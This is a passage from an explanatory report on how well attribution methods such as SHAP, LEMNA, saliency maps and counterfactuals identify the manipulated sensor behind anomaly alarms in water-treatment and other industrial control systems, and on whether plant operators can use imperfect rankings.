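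WaXAI (Mathuros, Venugopalan and Adepu, 2024) applies SHAP, LIME and two other explanation methods to two SWaT detectors. DeepSVDD is a neural network that learns a compact region containing normal data, and ECOD scores how unusual each reading is relative to the distribution of that signal's values. According to Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, at least one of the detectors flagged all but one of the 41 attacks. The article does not give the share of attacks in which an explanation named the right device. Mathuros and colleagues state in their abstract that they measured which explanation methods worked better.

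The detection figure is a reason for caution, because WaXAI missed only one attack and so must have raised alarms during at least four of the five listed attacks that had no physical impact. Something other than the attacks caused those alarms, so no explanation of them could correctly name an attacked device.

Two reports from Grenoble cover attacks that follow the plant's communication protocols but target the physical process. Kenmogne and Mocanu (2024) studied the performance and explainability of a detector for such attacks in *Explainable AI for Process-Aware Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*. Kenmogne describes applying SHAP and LIME to a simulated process and to SWaT data in a seminar summary, *An Explainable AI Framework for Process-Aware Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*. The explanations identified variables that influenced an alert. They also revealed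 violations of security patterns that checks against written specifications had missed, and an engineer could use these explanations to write new rules. The summary contains no accuracy figures.

In *ASTRO*, Yar, Lail and Shah (2026) trained a graph neural network on labelled attacks and reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.990 on SWaT. They used SHAP and LIME to explain one attack and published a plot from each method. They write that the SHAP plot confirms that the network located the attack correctly, because SHAP gives the highest scores to the targeted level sensors and the pumps connected to them.

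The paper's description of the LIME plot for the same attack mentions different devices, attributing the alarm to a flow rate above a limit while a valve stayed open. Both descriptions could be accurate about what the network reacted to, but an operator would inspect different equipment depending on which plot they saw. One attack is not enough to decide between the methods. The detector also raised about 20,000 false alarms on 496,800 seconds of normal data, or roughly an hour's worth a day. SHAP would divide up the score of each false alarm too, and the resulting plot would look just as convincing.

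### Tests on faults in other machines

A method can score well on a general test of explanation quality without finding the faulty component. Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues compared SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations in *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, using a simulated steel mill that rolls strip thinner in four stages. Their data had 42 variables and 20,000 records, of which 3% contained one of four faults. They trained eight detectors and explained the anomaly score itself.

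They mainly measured how faithful the explanations were to the detector. They replaced 20 randomly chosen variables of a faulty record with normal reference values, measured the change in anomaly score, and repeated this 100 times. An explanation is faithful if the sum of the replaced variables' attributions rises and falls with the change in score. SHAP did best with all eight detectors. LIME was reasonable for detectors built from decision trees but poor for the two autoencoders, which were the best at detecting faults.

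The measure suits SHAP particularly well because it closely resembles the way Kernel SHAP computes its attributions, while LIME's coefficients measure something different. Jakubowski and colleagues also took the reference values for their test from k-means clusters, a common choice of background data for SHAP.

The team knew which fault the simulation had inserted into each record, but they did not count how often the top-ranked variable was the faulty one. Their closest test measured how concentrated the scores were. When an electric motor lost efficiency, which affects only one variable, some of SHAP's explanations for the autoencoders put most of the score on a few variables, as they should. Scores can still be concentrated on the wrong variable, as they were for the backup pump in the ShaTS tests.

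*A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022) did use labels for the cause. Technicians marked which measurements were relevant to two real faults, a failing temperature sensor in a building's ventilation unit and a loss of fuel pressure in an aircraft engine. The ventilation data had 406 abnormal records with 12 measurements each. The paper compared SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, a method that adds up the detector's slopes along a path from a normal record to the abnormal one.

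They scored each explanation by its average difference from the label, which divides a total of 1 equally among the relevant measurements. Integrated gradients had the lowest error. However, this measure can give very different errors to two explanations that would not help a technician. If one of 12 measurements is relevant, an explanation that gives every measurement a score of zero has an error of 0.083, while one that divides the score evenly among all 12 has an error of 0.153.

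The result also conflicts with the controlled test of Fung and colleagues, in which integrated gradients did worse than plain saliency maps on every plant. The choice of normal record may explain the conflict. For each fault, Sipple and Youssef picked the closest normal record from several groups of normal behaviour, while Fung and colleagues used the average of all normal data. An average can be a poor example of normal operation. If the toy tank runs one pump half the time and two pumps the other half, its average state has 1.5 pumps running, which never happens.

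## How do the timing and the type of attack change the result?

In the main comparison by Fung and colleagues, SHAP and LEMNA explained the 50 time steps before each alarm and did worse than raw errors. Those steps contain mostly normal readings if the detector raises the alarm seconds after an attack begins, but they show the whole plant reacting if the alarm comes minutes later.

### Three windows for one attack

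The GRU detector took more than 100 seconds to raise an alarm in the SWaT attack on the chemical sensor AIT504 (attack 10 in Fung and colleagues' numbering). The alarm came only after the shutdown of the reverse-osmosis stage had disturbed other signals.

With a full recording, an analyst could explain any of three windows.

| Window | False AIT504 readings | Rest of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds before the attack starts | 0 of 50 | Normal |
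| First 50 seconds of the attack | 50 of 50 | Starting to react |
| 50 seconds before the alarm | 50 of 50 | Reacting strongly |

An explanation of the window before the attack can't identify AIT504, because all of that sensor's readings in the window are true. An operator would get this window if the detector raised the alarm at the first false reading.

The window an operator would have had is the one before the alarm. It is full of false AIT504 readings, but it also shows a treatment stage shutting down. SHAP and LEMNA explain only the prediction with the largest error, which by then may be for a device that is responding correctly.

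In start-aligned attribution, the detector reads the first 50 time steps of the attack and predicts the 51st. This helps because every AIT504 reading in that window is false and the other devices have had little time to react. Fung and colleagues call this the "best-guess" timing because during an attack the plant's defenders don't know when it began.

### Early and late alarms

The table groups the detected manipulations by how many time steps passed between the start of the manipulation and the first alarm. It gives each method's AvgRank at detection time.

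| Detector | Delay | Manipulations | Raw errors | Saliency maps | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0–49 | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| CNN | 50–99 | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| CNN | 100 or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |
| GRU | 0–49 | 38 | 0.205 | 0.248 | 0.207 | 0.402 |
| GRU | 50–99 | 12 | 0.101 | 0.085 | 0.071 | 0.093 |
| GRU | 100 or more | 36 | 0.087 | 0.237 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
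| LSTM | 0–49 | 56 | 0.200 | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.359 |
| LSTM | 50–99 | 9 | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| LSTM | 100 or more | 48 | 0.149 | 0.242 | 0.211 | 0.114 |

Nearly half of all alarms came within the first 50 steps of an attack, and the rankings for those alarms were the worst in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and explanation method. If an attacker falsifies one SWaT sensor and the alarm sounds ten seconds later, only 10 of the 2,550 numbers in the detector's input window are false.

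Early alarms degrade LEMNA's explanations the most. The reason may be its fused-lasso constraint, which is poorly suited to a window in which the attack starts partway through.

Only some of the methods do worse when the alarm comes late. With a delay of 100 steps or more, SHAP and saliency maps are clearly worse than in the middle group, which fits the idea that the plant's reaction hides the cause. LEMNA does about as well as in the middle group, and raw errors do better with two of the three detectors. However, the middle group is very small, and each group contains different attacks, so something other than the delay may explain part of the pattern.

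### Windows that start with the attack

Start-aligned attribution gives all three detectors the same input for each attack, regardless of when they raised the alarm. LEMNA's AvgRank fell from 0.246 to 0.112 with the CNN, from 0.242 to 0.083 with the GRU and from 0.236 to 0.107 with the LSTM. In a plant with 51 signals, an operator would check four to six devices instead of about 12.

SHAP improved less across the three networks, from 0.224, 0.193 and 0.214 to 0.167, 0.139 and 0.171. Raw errors improved slightly with the CNN and got slightly worse with the other two.

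| Detector | Attacks | Raw errors | Saliency maps | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Detected | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.167 | 0.112 |
| CNN | Missed | 0.334 | 0.180 | 0.172 | 0.106 |
| GRU | Detected | 0.146 | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.083 |
| GRU | Missed | 0.352 | 0.186 | 0.184 | 0.136 |
| LSTM | Detected | 0.177 | 0.192 | 0.171 | 0.107 |
| LSTM | Missed | 0.379 | 0.178 | 0.195 | 0.111 |

Fung and colleagues conclude from these results that the attribution methods outperform raw errors when the window begins with the attack. For detected attacks, this is clearly true only of LEMNA. SHAP and raw errors are within 0.007 of each other with every detector.

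The gap between raw errors and the other methods is much wider for attacks that the detector missed. Raw errors fail there because errors too small to raise an alarm are usually too small to single out a device. SHAP, LEMNA and saliency maps did about as well on missed attacks as on detected ones, and LEMNA with the CNN did slightly better on the missed ones.

The signal rankings from these methods could help an analyst who already suspects an attack and is searching the data historian, the plant's archive of process data. Fung and colleagues recommend this use because an analyst working afterwards can try several possible start times for the attack. A ranking alone is not evidence of an attack, because the methods also rank the signals in a normal window.

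### Coping without the start time

An operator who doesn't know when an attack started can still avoid the worst windows. Without the alarms from the first 50 steps, LEMNA's detection-time AvgRank is 0.101 with the CNN, 0.116 with the GRU and 0.115 with the LSTM, close to its start-aligned results. This suggests waiting about 50 seconds after an alarm before running LEMNA, so that a continuing attack fills the window. The same wait may make SHAP's results worse if the alarm was already late.

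Some published success rates for other methods also depend on hindsight. Franco de la Peña and colleagues got 14 correct out of 21 with ShaTS by averaging its scores over every window of an attack before picking the top device, which requires knowing when the attack started and ended. An operator in the first minute of an attack would have only a few of those windows.

Mishra and colleagues measured how soon and how steadily a method finds the cause. They combine two numbers:

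- *E* = 1 − (delay until an attacked signal first enters the top *k*) / (length of the attack)
- *A* = the share of the attack during which at least one attacked signal is in the top *k*

The final score is their harmonic mean, 2*EA*/(*E* + *A*), which is low if either number is low. Suppose an attack lasts ten minutes, and the attacked sensor enters the top three after one minute and is there for half of the attack. Then *E* is 0.9, *A* is 0.5 and the score is 0.64.

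On SWaT, with *k* = 3, Kernel SHAP scored 0.064 and ShaTS 0.422. Conditional attribution, the method proposed in the paper that reports these results, scored 0.503 or 0.504 depending on how it searched for similar normal windows. Because *E* measures delay relative to the length of the attack, a method that took an hour to find the cause of SWaT's 9.5-hour attack would still get an *E* of 0.89. A one-minute delay in the seven-minute attack on level sensor LIT-301 would get 0.86. The score is therefore a poor guide to how many minutes an operator would wait.

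### Small manipulations

Fung and colleagues also tested which kinds of attack are hardest to attribute, using start-aligned windows for all 156 manipulations. They measured the size of a manipulation as

magnitude = |max(*x*′) − mean(*x*)| / standard deviation(*x*)

where *x*′ is the false signal and *x* is the same signal in normal operation. Because the sizes vary so widely, they used the logarithm.

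Larger manipulations got better rankings with every method. Across the three neural networks, the correlation between log magnitude and AvgRank was between −0.52 and −0.54 for LEMNA, between −0.50 and −0.60 for SHAP and between −0.34 and −0.45 for raw errors. Size accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in LEMNA's ranks, as measured by the squared correlation.

The toy tank shows why a small manipulation is hard to attribute. If the inflow sensor reads 2.2 instead of 2, the detector's mismatch is only −0.2. If ordinary noise also makes the level change read −0.3 at that moment, the mismatch becomes −0.5 and the score 0.25. SHAP then assigns 0.15 of the score to the level sensor, which was not attacked, and 0.10 to the falsified inflow sensor.

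The large manipulations, which the methods attribute best, are also the ones an operator is most likely to spot without them.

### Sensors, continuous actuators and on/off actuators

The type of device made an even clearer difference. The table shows the start-aligned AvgRank with the CNN.

| Method | Sensors | Continuous actuators | On/off actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw errors | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
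| Saliency maps | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

In a plant with 50 signals, LEMNA would rank an attacked continuous actuator about second on average, a sensor about fourth and an on/off actuator about 15th. The pattern was similar for the other two networks. Fung and colleagues suggest that the attribution methods pick up connections between actuators and sensors that raw errors miss. They say the results for valves and pumps are poor because the methods treat on/off states as continuous values.

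The comparison also mixes the type of actuator with the type of plant. The published group averages match the overall averages if 33 of the 60 actuator manipulations targeted continuous actuators and 27 targeted on/off ones. The simulated chemical plant had exactly 33 actuator manipulations and the two water plants had 27, so the continuous actuators almost certainly all come from the simulator, where the team changed one signal at a time by 2 to 5 standard deviations. LEMNA's 0.034 may reflect those easier conditions as well as the type of actuator.

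### Attacks on several signals

LEMNA also did much worse when an attacker manipulated several signals at once. With the CNN, its AvgRank (lower is better) rose from 0.070 for single manipulations to 0.252 for those that were part of a larger attack. SHAP rose from 0.151 to 0.231 and saliency maps from 0.160 to 0.205, so LEMNA went from the best of the three to the worst.

Overlap between the effects of the manipulations, in the plant and in the detector's predictions, is a more likely cause of the drop than the fact that two manipulated signals can't both rank first. In a plant with 51 signals, that limit only raises the AvgRank of a perfect ranking from 0.020 for one manipulated signal to 0.029 for two.

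LEMNA's difference between 0.070 and 0.252 largely reflects the difference between a simulated plant and two real ones. Judging by the averages, about 34 of the 156 manipulations belonged to multi-signal attacks, all of them in the water plants. Of the 122 single manipulations, 89 came from the simulator.

*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* found the opposite pattern within SWaT, where SHAP and LEMNA both had a clearly better AvgRank on multi-signal attacks than on all attacks together. Using a single plant avoids comparing a simulator with real equipment, but the multi-signal result covers only eight detected attacks. It is unclear from the two studies whether attacking several signals makes attribution harder.

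Gradual manipulations seem harder to attribute than sudden ones, but Fung and colleagues base this on only five cases, all in the simulated plant.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is not model-agnostic, because it needs the detector's internal gradients. Fung and colleagues compute it as

saliency = input × (slope of the anomaly score with respect to that input)

One backward pass through a neural network calculates all 2,550 slopes for a SWaT window, so a saliency map takes far less computation than SHAP or LEMNA.

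At the tank's alarm, the slopes are −6 for level change, +6 for inflow and −12 for the pumps. Multiplying them by the readings of −2, 5 and 2 gives saliencies of 12, 30 and −24, so the false inflow sensor ranks first. But when the attacker makes the inflow sensor read 0 and the controller has not yet reacted, the sensor's saliency is 0 however steep its slope, while the pumps' saliency is 8.

The problem disappears if the data is shifted so that each signal's normal value is zero, because the inputs are then distances from normal. In the first attack, the values become 12 for level change, 18 for inflow and −12 for the pumps, which are twice SHAP's shares. In the low-reading attack, inflow gets the whole 8. The values are proportional to SHAP's because the tank's score is the square of a linear formula that equals 0 in normal running. A neural network's score has a more complicated shape,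 so its saliency map and SHAP values can differ.

In the controlled test with one altered signal, the saliency map did as well as SHAP on the SWaT CNN, with an average rank of 2.6. Three refinements that improve explanations of images did worse on plant data. SmoothGrad averages the map over 50 noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients compares the input with a single average of normal data, and expected gradients compares it with random samples of normal data. Fung and colleagues suggest that added noise doesn't help because plant signals follow more precise dynamics than images, and that no small set of references represents normal operation well.

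### A weighted combination

Since each method has different weaknesses, Fung and colleagues combine three of them. They normalise the scores from raw errors (*E*), saliency maps (*S*) and LEMNA (*L*), and then add them up:

- score of a sensor = *E* + *S* + *L*
- score of an actuator = *E* + β*S* + β*L*

The weight β is used because raw errors were found to be a poor guide to which actuators were attacked. With the CNN, the best β was between 1.5 and 3.25 on all three plants, for both detection-time and start-aligned windows. The recommended value is 2.5.

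The formula described as a weighted average of the three methods' scores doesn't divide by the weights, so it favours actuators. With β = 2.5, an actuator with a normalised score of 0.15 from each method gets 0.15 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.9. A sensor needs 0.3 from each method to match it. This helps when the attacker has manipulated an actuator, but in an attack like the one on LIT-301, it also raises the score of the pump that the controller switched on in response to the false reading.

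Raw errors start out accurate and get worse as the plant reacts, while saliency maps and LEMNA start out inaccurate and improve as the window fills with false readings. The combination of methods had a lower AvgRank than any single method at most time steps, and it did best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. Because that time is counted from the alarm, an operator can use it without knowing when the attack began.

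Fung and colleagues chose the weight β and the timing on the same attacks they used to measure the improvement, so a new plant might need different values. They included β = 1, the plain sum, among the values they tried, so the best β could not have done worse than the plain sum on those attacks.

The sample output published with their code shows how much the results for one attack can differ from the average. For a single SWaT attack, the manipulated signal's average rank over the 150 time steps starting at the alarm was 1.3 with saliency maps, 2.8 with the combination, 13.8 with LEMNA, 14.0 with raw errors and 16.4 with SHAP. Saliency maps did better than the combination here, although they ranked the signal only 15th at the moment of the alarm.

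### Later tests and other plants

Studies from 2025 and 2026 test parts of these findings, mostly on the same plants. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* used the 50 time steps after the alarm, which include the recommended 25 to 50 seconds. LEMNA's AvgRank on SWaT was 0.302, worse than the 0.236 that Fung and colleagues found for the LSTM at the moment of the alarm across all three plants. On WADI, LEMNA's AvgRank was far better. Waiting therefore doesn't guarantee a good ranking, and the plant may matter more than the delay. The study did not test the weighted combination.

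Mishra and colleagues tested conditional attribution on a blast furnace by adding artificial anomalies to single sensors and to groups of related sensors. They report that it consistently found the altered sensors, including at the earliest stages of a deviation, but they give no success rates. A delay of 50 time steps may matter much less in a furnace, where reactions take hours, than in a water plant, where an attack can be over in minutes.

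*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) studies false data in signals from PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University, including cases where several signals are false at once. It groups SHAP values into time windows and compares a signal's contributions between recordings where its readings are false and recordings where they are true. This test differs from ranking every signal after an alarm, so it can't confirm or contradict the effect of start-aligned windows.

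The reactor study also uses hand-written rules to find the faulty sensors. One rule compares the reported rate of change in the neutron count with a rate calculated from the counts. Another checks whether the control rods' reported state matches their actual movement. When a reading breaks one of these rules, the operator knows which two or three signals to compare, regardless of when the attack began.

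## Can plant operators use an imperfect ranking?

A ranking that often puts the wrong device first can still save an operator time, as long as the attacked device is usually near the top and each check is quick. They can check the first device and, if nothing is wrong, move on to the next. Researchers have asked only a few of the people who would do this checking whether they could use such a ranking.

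### What happens after an alarm

For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners who work on protecting such systems. Practitioners raise alarms, coordinate the operators' response, and later analyse the data to improve the alarm rules. They often struggled with diagnosis, where a ranking would help.

Few plant operators would have a ranking to use, because AI-based detectors are uncommon in practice. The interviews identified limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology as barriers, and the team's poster, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, also lists regulatory requirements. Hand-written rules are also the norm in other industrial settings, and every company interviewed for *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024) used them.

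Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts* describes how engineers review each alarm for its purpose, priority and required response, so a rule-based alarm, such as one for a high tank level, should come with a response for the operator to follow. No single response fits an anomaly score computed from 51 signals. A ranking partly makes up for this, because the operator can look up the procedures for the devices at the top.

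The practitioners Fung et al. (2024) surveyed suggested similar uses. Two would use a ranking to choose follow-up tests and consult runbooks (written procedures for known situations). Two others would combine it with control-system logs in the software that collects security events. If level sensor LIT-301 ranked first, for example, security staff could search the logs for changes to the controller that reads it. Asiri et al. (2025) list unexpected configuration changes among the signs that an attacker has got into a control system.

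Operators also have their own way of finding a cause. Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, in *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, observed and interviewed ten control-room operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. When an important variable drifted, the operators plotted it on one chart with related variables and checked up to the past eight hours for an obvious deviation. If that failed, they searched weeks, months or even a year of records for a similar situation to see what had worked then.

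An operator could use a ranking to choose which ten of 51 signals to plot, and the chart would show which of them moved first. This could correct some of the ranking's mistakes. In the SWaT attack on AIT504, the false reading appeared well before the GRU's alarm, so it would stand out on a chart of the last ten minutes even if AIT504 ranked eighth. The chart would not include AIT504 if it ranked below tenth.

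### Alarms without an attacker

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA always rank some feature first, even when nobody has attacked the plant. Three participants in *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* received emails about possible anomalies and ignored them because of false alerts. People who ignore such emails would not read a ranking attached to them.

Some false alarms have a harmless cause that a ranking could help identify. In *99% False Positives*, a study of security analysts working outside industrial plants, 21 practitioners attributed most false positives to legitimate activity that had correctly triggered a rule. If the top three signals all belong to a filter that a technician is cleaning, the operator can close the alarm quickly.

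A ranking cannot distinguish a forged reading from a broken sensor, since the detector treats both the same way. This matters because staff respond differently to attacks and faults, according to practitioners questioned for *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020). One of them said that nobody needs to shut down a whole system for what may be a fault.

### Seven practitioners rate invented rankings

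Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people about whether a ranking with errors would be useful. They showed each participant a sample output for a SWaT attack that listed some of the signals with their values and attribution scores. The team varied the number of signals listed and the chance that the list omitted the attacked one. Participants rated each version from 1 ("not at all useful") to 5 ("extremely useful"). The table gives the average rating, with the chance of omission in brackets.

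| Signals shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |
| All 34 | 2.43 (0%) | | |

(The list stops at 34 because the team used an earlier version of the SWaT data with fewer signals.)

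The full list always includes the attacked signal, yet its ratings averaged only 2.43. Participants evidently wanted a list that ruled some signals out but still included the attacked one. A list of ten signals with a 40% chance of omitting the attacked one averaged 1.57, so at least three of the seven participants gave it the lowest possible rating.

Fung and colleagues conclude that operators want to see 10 to 20 signals. That holds for a given method, because a longer list omits the culprit less often. But the longer lists in the survey also had lower error rates. When both lists had a 10% chance of omission, five signals scored 4.14 and twenty scored 3.14. The five-signal list also scored higher at 30% and 40%, the two tied at 20%, and the twenty-signal list scored 0.14 higher at 5%. A short list from a more accurate method may therefore be more useful to an operator than a longer list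 from a weaker one.

With seven participants, one person giving a score one point higher raises the average by 0.14. The large differences, such as 4.29 against 1.57, are unlikely to come from one unusual participant, but the survey is too small to show whether ten signals are better than twenty. Most participants were also not control-room operators. They included two security engineers, a consultant and a chief information security officer, and the only participant whose title mentioned operations supervised the ground control of unmanned vehicles.

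Survey participants rated a ranking of signals without using it to diagnose anything, and they did so after learning its error rate, which an operator in a real plant would not know. The scenario was a real attack, so nobody rated a ranking for a false alarm, where every entry is wrong.

### How the invented error rates compare with measured ones

Fung and colleagues chose the error rates from early estimates. They later found that the high rates roughly matched those of raw-error ranking with the LSTM on SWaT, and the medium rates roughly matched those of their weighted combination of methods. Subtracting a measured top-5 or top-10 accuracy from 100% gives the corresponding error rate. The figures for SHAP, LEMNA and LIME below come from the 2025 study that compared them with a factorization machine.

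| List | Culprit missing from top 5 | Culprit missing from top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, low | 10% | 5% |
| Survey, medium | 30% | 20% |
| Survey, high | 50% | 40% |
| Raw errors, GRU, three plants | 37% | 28% |
| Raw errors, CNN, three plants | 43% | 32% |
| Raw errors, LSTM, three plants | 45% | 34% |
| SHAP, LSTM, WADI | 28% | 25% |
| LEMNA, LSTM, WADI | 28% | 28% |
| LIME, LSTM, WADI | 99% | 98% |
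| SHAP, LSTM, SWaT | 79% | not given |
| LEMNA, LSTM, SWaT | 80% | not given |
| LIME, LSTM, SWaT | 90% | not given |

Survey participants called a list of five or ten signals very useful only at the low error rates, and no method comes near those rates. SHAP and LEMNA are close to the medium rates on WADI, but on SWaT they are worse than the worst five-signal list in the survey, which scored 1.57.

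Fung and colleagues expect operators to find the weighted combination "moderately useful", which is a rating of 3. At the medium error rates, only the list of twenty signals reached that level, with an average of 3.14 from seven ratings. If those ratings had added up to two points less, the average would have been below 3.

The difference in plant size puts the methods at a disadvantage in the comparison. Ten signals picked at random would include the culprit 29% of the time among the survey's 34 signals, but only 8% of the time among WADI's 123. However, the measured rates leave out attacks that the detector missed, which makes the methods look better.

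### People who used explanations on a task

*Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS*, a 2026 review of 40 studies, reports that SHAP and LIME improve analysts' trust and speed in security operations centres, but that few studies have involved industrial operators. More trust helps only if the explanation is right, because an operator who trusts a wrong ranking may go to the wrong pump first.

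*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) found no significant difference in how well people judged whether a classifier's alerts were correct with and without SHAP values. The 159 participants had basic knowledge of explainable machine learning. The SHAP values affected how they reasoned, but the classifier's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence.

Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, worked with 14 control-room operators from mining and pulp production. Their dashboard explained forecasts rather than alarms, and it showed a weight for each sensor. To test whether operators understood the explanations, the team covered a forecast with a sheet of paper and asked them to predict it from the rest of the screen. Only 4 of the 13 operators counted relied on explanations such as the sensor weights.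 (The team recruited six operators from pulp and eight from mining, but counts seven and six in this result.)

The other operators looked at the sensors they normally watch and predicted where the process was heading. This is sensible, but operators then have to break years of habit to use an explanation. All eight mining operators struggled to find the information they needed, and follow-up questions revealed that the dashboard lacked sensors they usually consult. A top-ten list that hides the other 41 signals could cause the same trouble.

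Operators used the weights to decide which sensors to examine more closely, and they might use a ranking of suspect sensors the same way. Those who knew little about AI had significant gaps in their understanding of the weights. A SHAP value of −6 for a pump that is working properly would probably be no easier to interpret.

Explanations also take time to read. *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes a University at Buffalo researcher's interviews with 32 security professionals in industries such as finance and health care. AI tools reduced the number of alerts, but staff then had to interpret explanations, confidence scores and evidence trails.

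### How rarely detectors come with explanations

*Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS* reports that only two of ten recent studies of intrusion detection in industrial systems implement explanation methods, but it is inconsistent about which two. It names the study by Oyedotun and colleagues both times, but the other is by Kenmogne and Mocanu in one place and by Ghazi and colleagues in another. The review's table of seven studies lists some kind of explanation for four, including causal explanations and simple feature importance, so the count depends on what qualifies as an explanation.

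The system by Oyedotun and colleagues uses both SHAP and LIME and has an accuracy of 92%. However, its precision for attacks is only 0.49, so about half of its attack alarms are false, and the explanations of those alarms describe attacks that did not happen.

The review argues that different staff need different explanations. An operator who has seconds or minutes to judge an alarm needs a few top signals and a confidence level. A control engineer who investigates for hours benefits from chains of cause and effect and "what if" questions.

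### Which readings would have to change?

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the readings that would stop the alarm. At the toy tank's alarm, the score would return to 0 if the inflow sensor read 2, if the level rose by 1, or if 3.5 pumps were running. The operator can check each possibility. The number of running pumps must be whole, and a look at the tank would confirm that the level is falling, which leaves the inflow sensor.

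Shi, Srinivasan and Pashami generated counterfactual explanations for SWaT and WADI in *Counterfactual Explanation for Anomaly Detection using Graph Neural Network*. Their detector links related sensors in a graph, predicts each sensor's value and uses the largest scaled prediction error as the anomaly score. The explanation then takes three steps.

1. Pick the two signals with the largest scaled errors.
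2. Add the signal with the next largest error among those linked to them in the graph.
3. Change only these three signals, a little at a time, until the detector calls the window normal or 100 rounds have passed. A penalty keeps the changes small.

The third step needs the detector's gradients, so the method is not model-agnostic.

| Result | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that stopped the alarm | 97.4% | 57.2% |
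| Share of signals changed | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| Explanations that stopped the alarm, any signal may change | 90.1% | 51.5% |
| Share of signals changed, any signal may change | 77.1% | 15.5% |

The short explanations change about three signals in SWaT and one in WADI, few enough that an operator could read them at a glance. In WADI, though, 43% of the attempts did not stop the alarm, and in those cases the operator would get no valid explanation.

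The graph made little difference in Shi and colleagues' tests, although they credit it for the method's success. On SWaT, changing the two signals with the largest errors stopped 96.8% of alarms, and also changing the linked signal raised this to 97.4%. On WADI, changing the linked signal as well lowered the percentage slightly.

Shi and colleagues did not count how often the changed signals included the attacked one. Their method can name only signals with large errors and their neighbours in the graph, so it shares much of the weakness of raw-error ranking. In their example, an attacker set the flow sensor FIT-401 to 0, and pump P-501 switched off in response. The explanation raises both the flow reading and the pump's state. The two changes are consistent, but they don't tell the operator that the flow reading was false and the pump had really switched off. Shi and colleagues say that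 their explanations improve operators' trust and troubleshooting, but they did not test them with operators.

Zhang and colleagues tested counterfactuals on operators, drawing them from real records instead of altered readings. Their prototype forecasts the kappa value, a measure of the lignin left in the pulp, which should stay near 30. It finds the five past situations most similar to the given one in which the value stayed between 27 and 32, and shows them next to the importance of each sensor. Five operators tried it at their plant. They preferred having both kinds of explanation to just one, and they liked the comparison with past records because they already work that way.

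The operators struggled to judge how similar a past situation was to the present one and wanted more context. Operators would have the same difficulty if a plant displayed the normal windows that conditional attribution retrieves for each signal, but the windows would at least give them something to compare with the alarm, unlike a list of scores.
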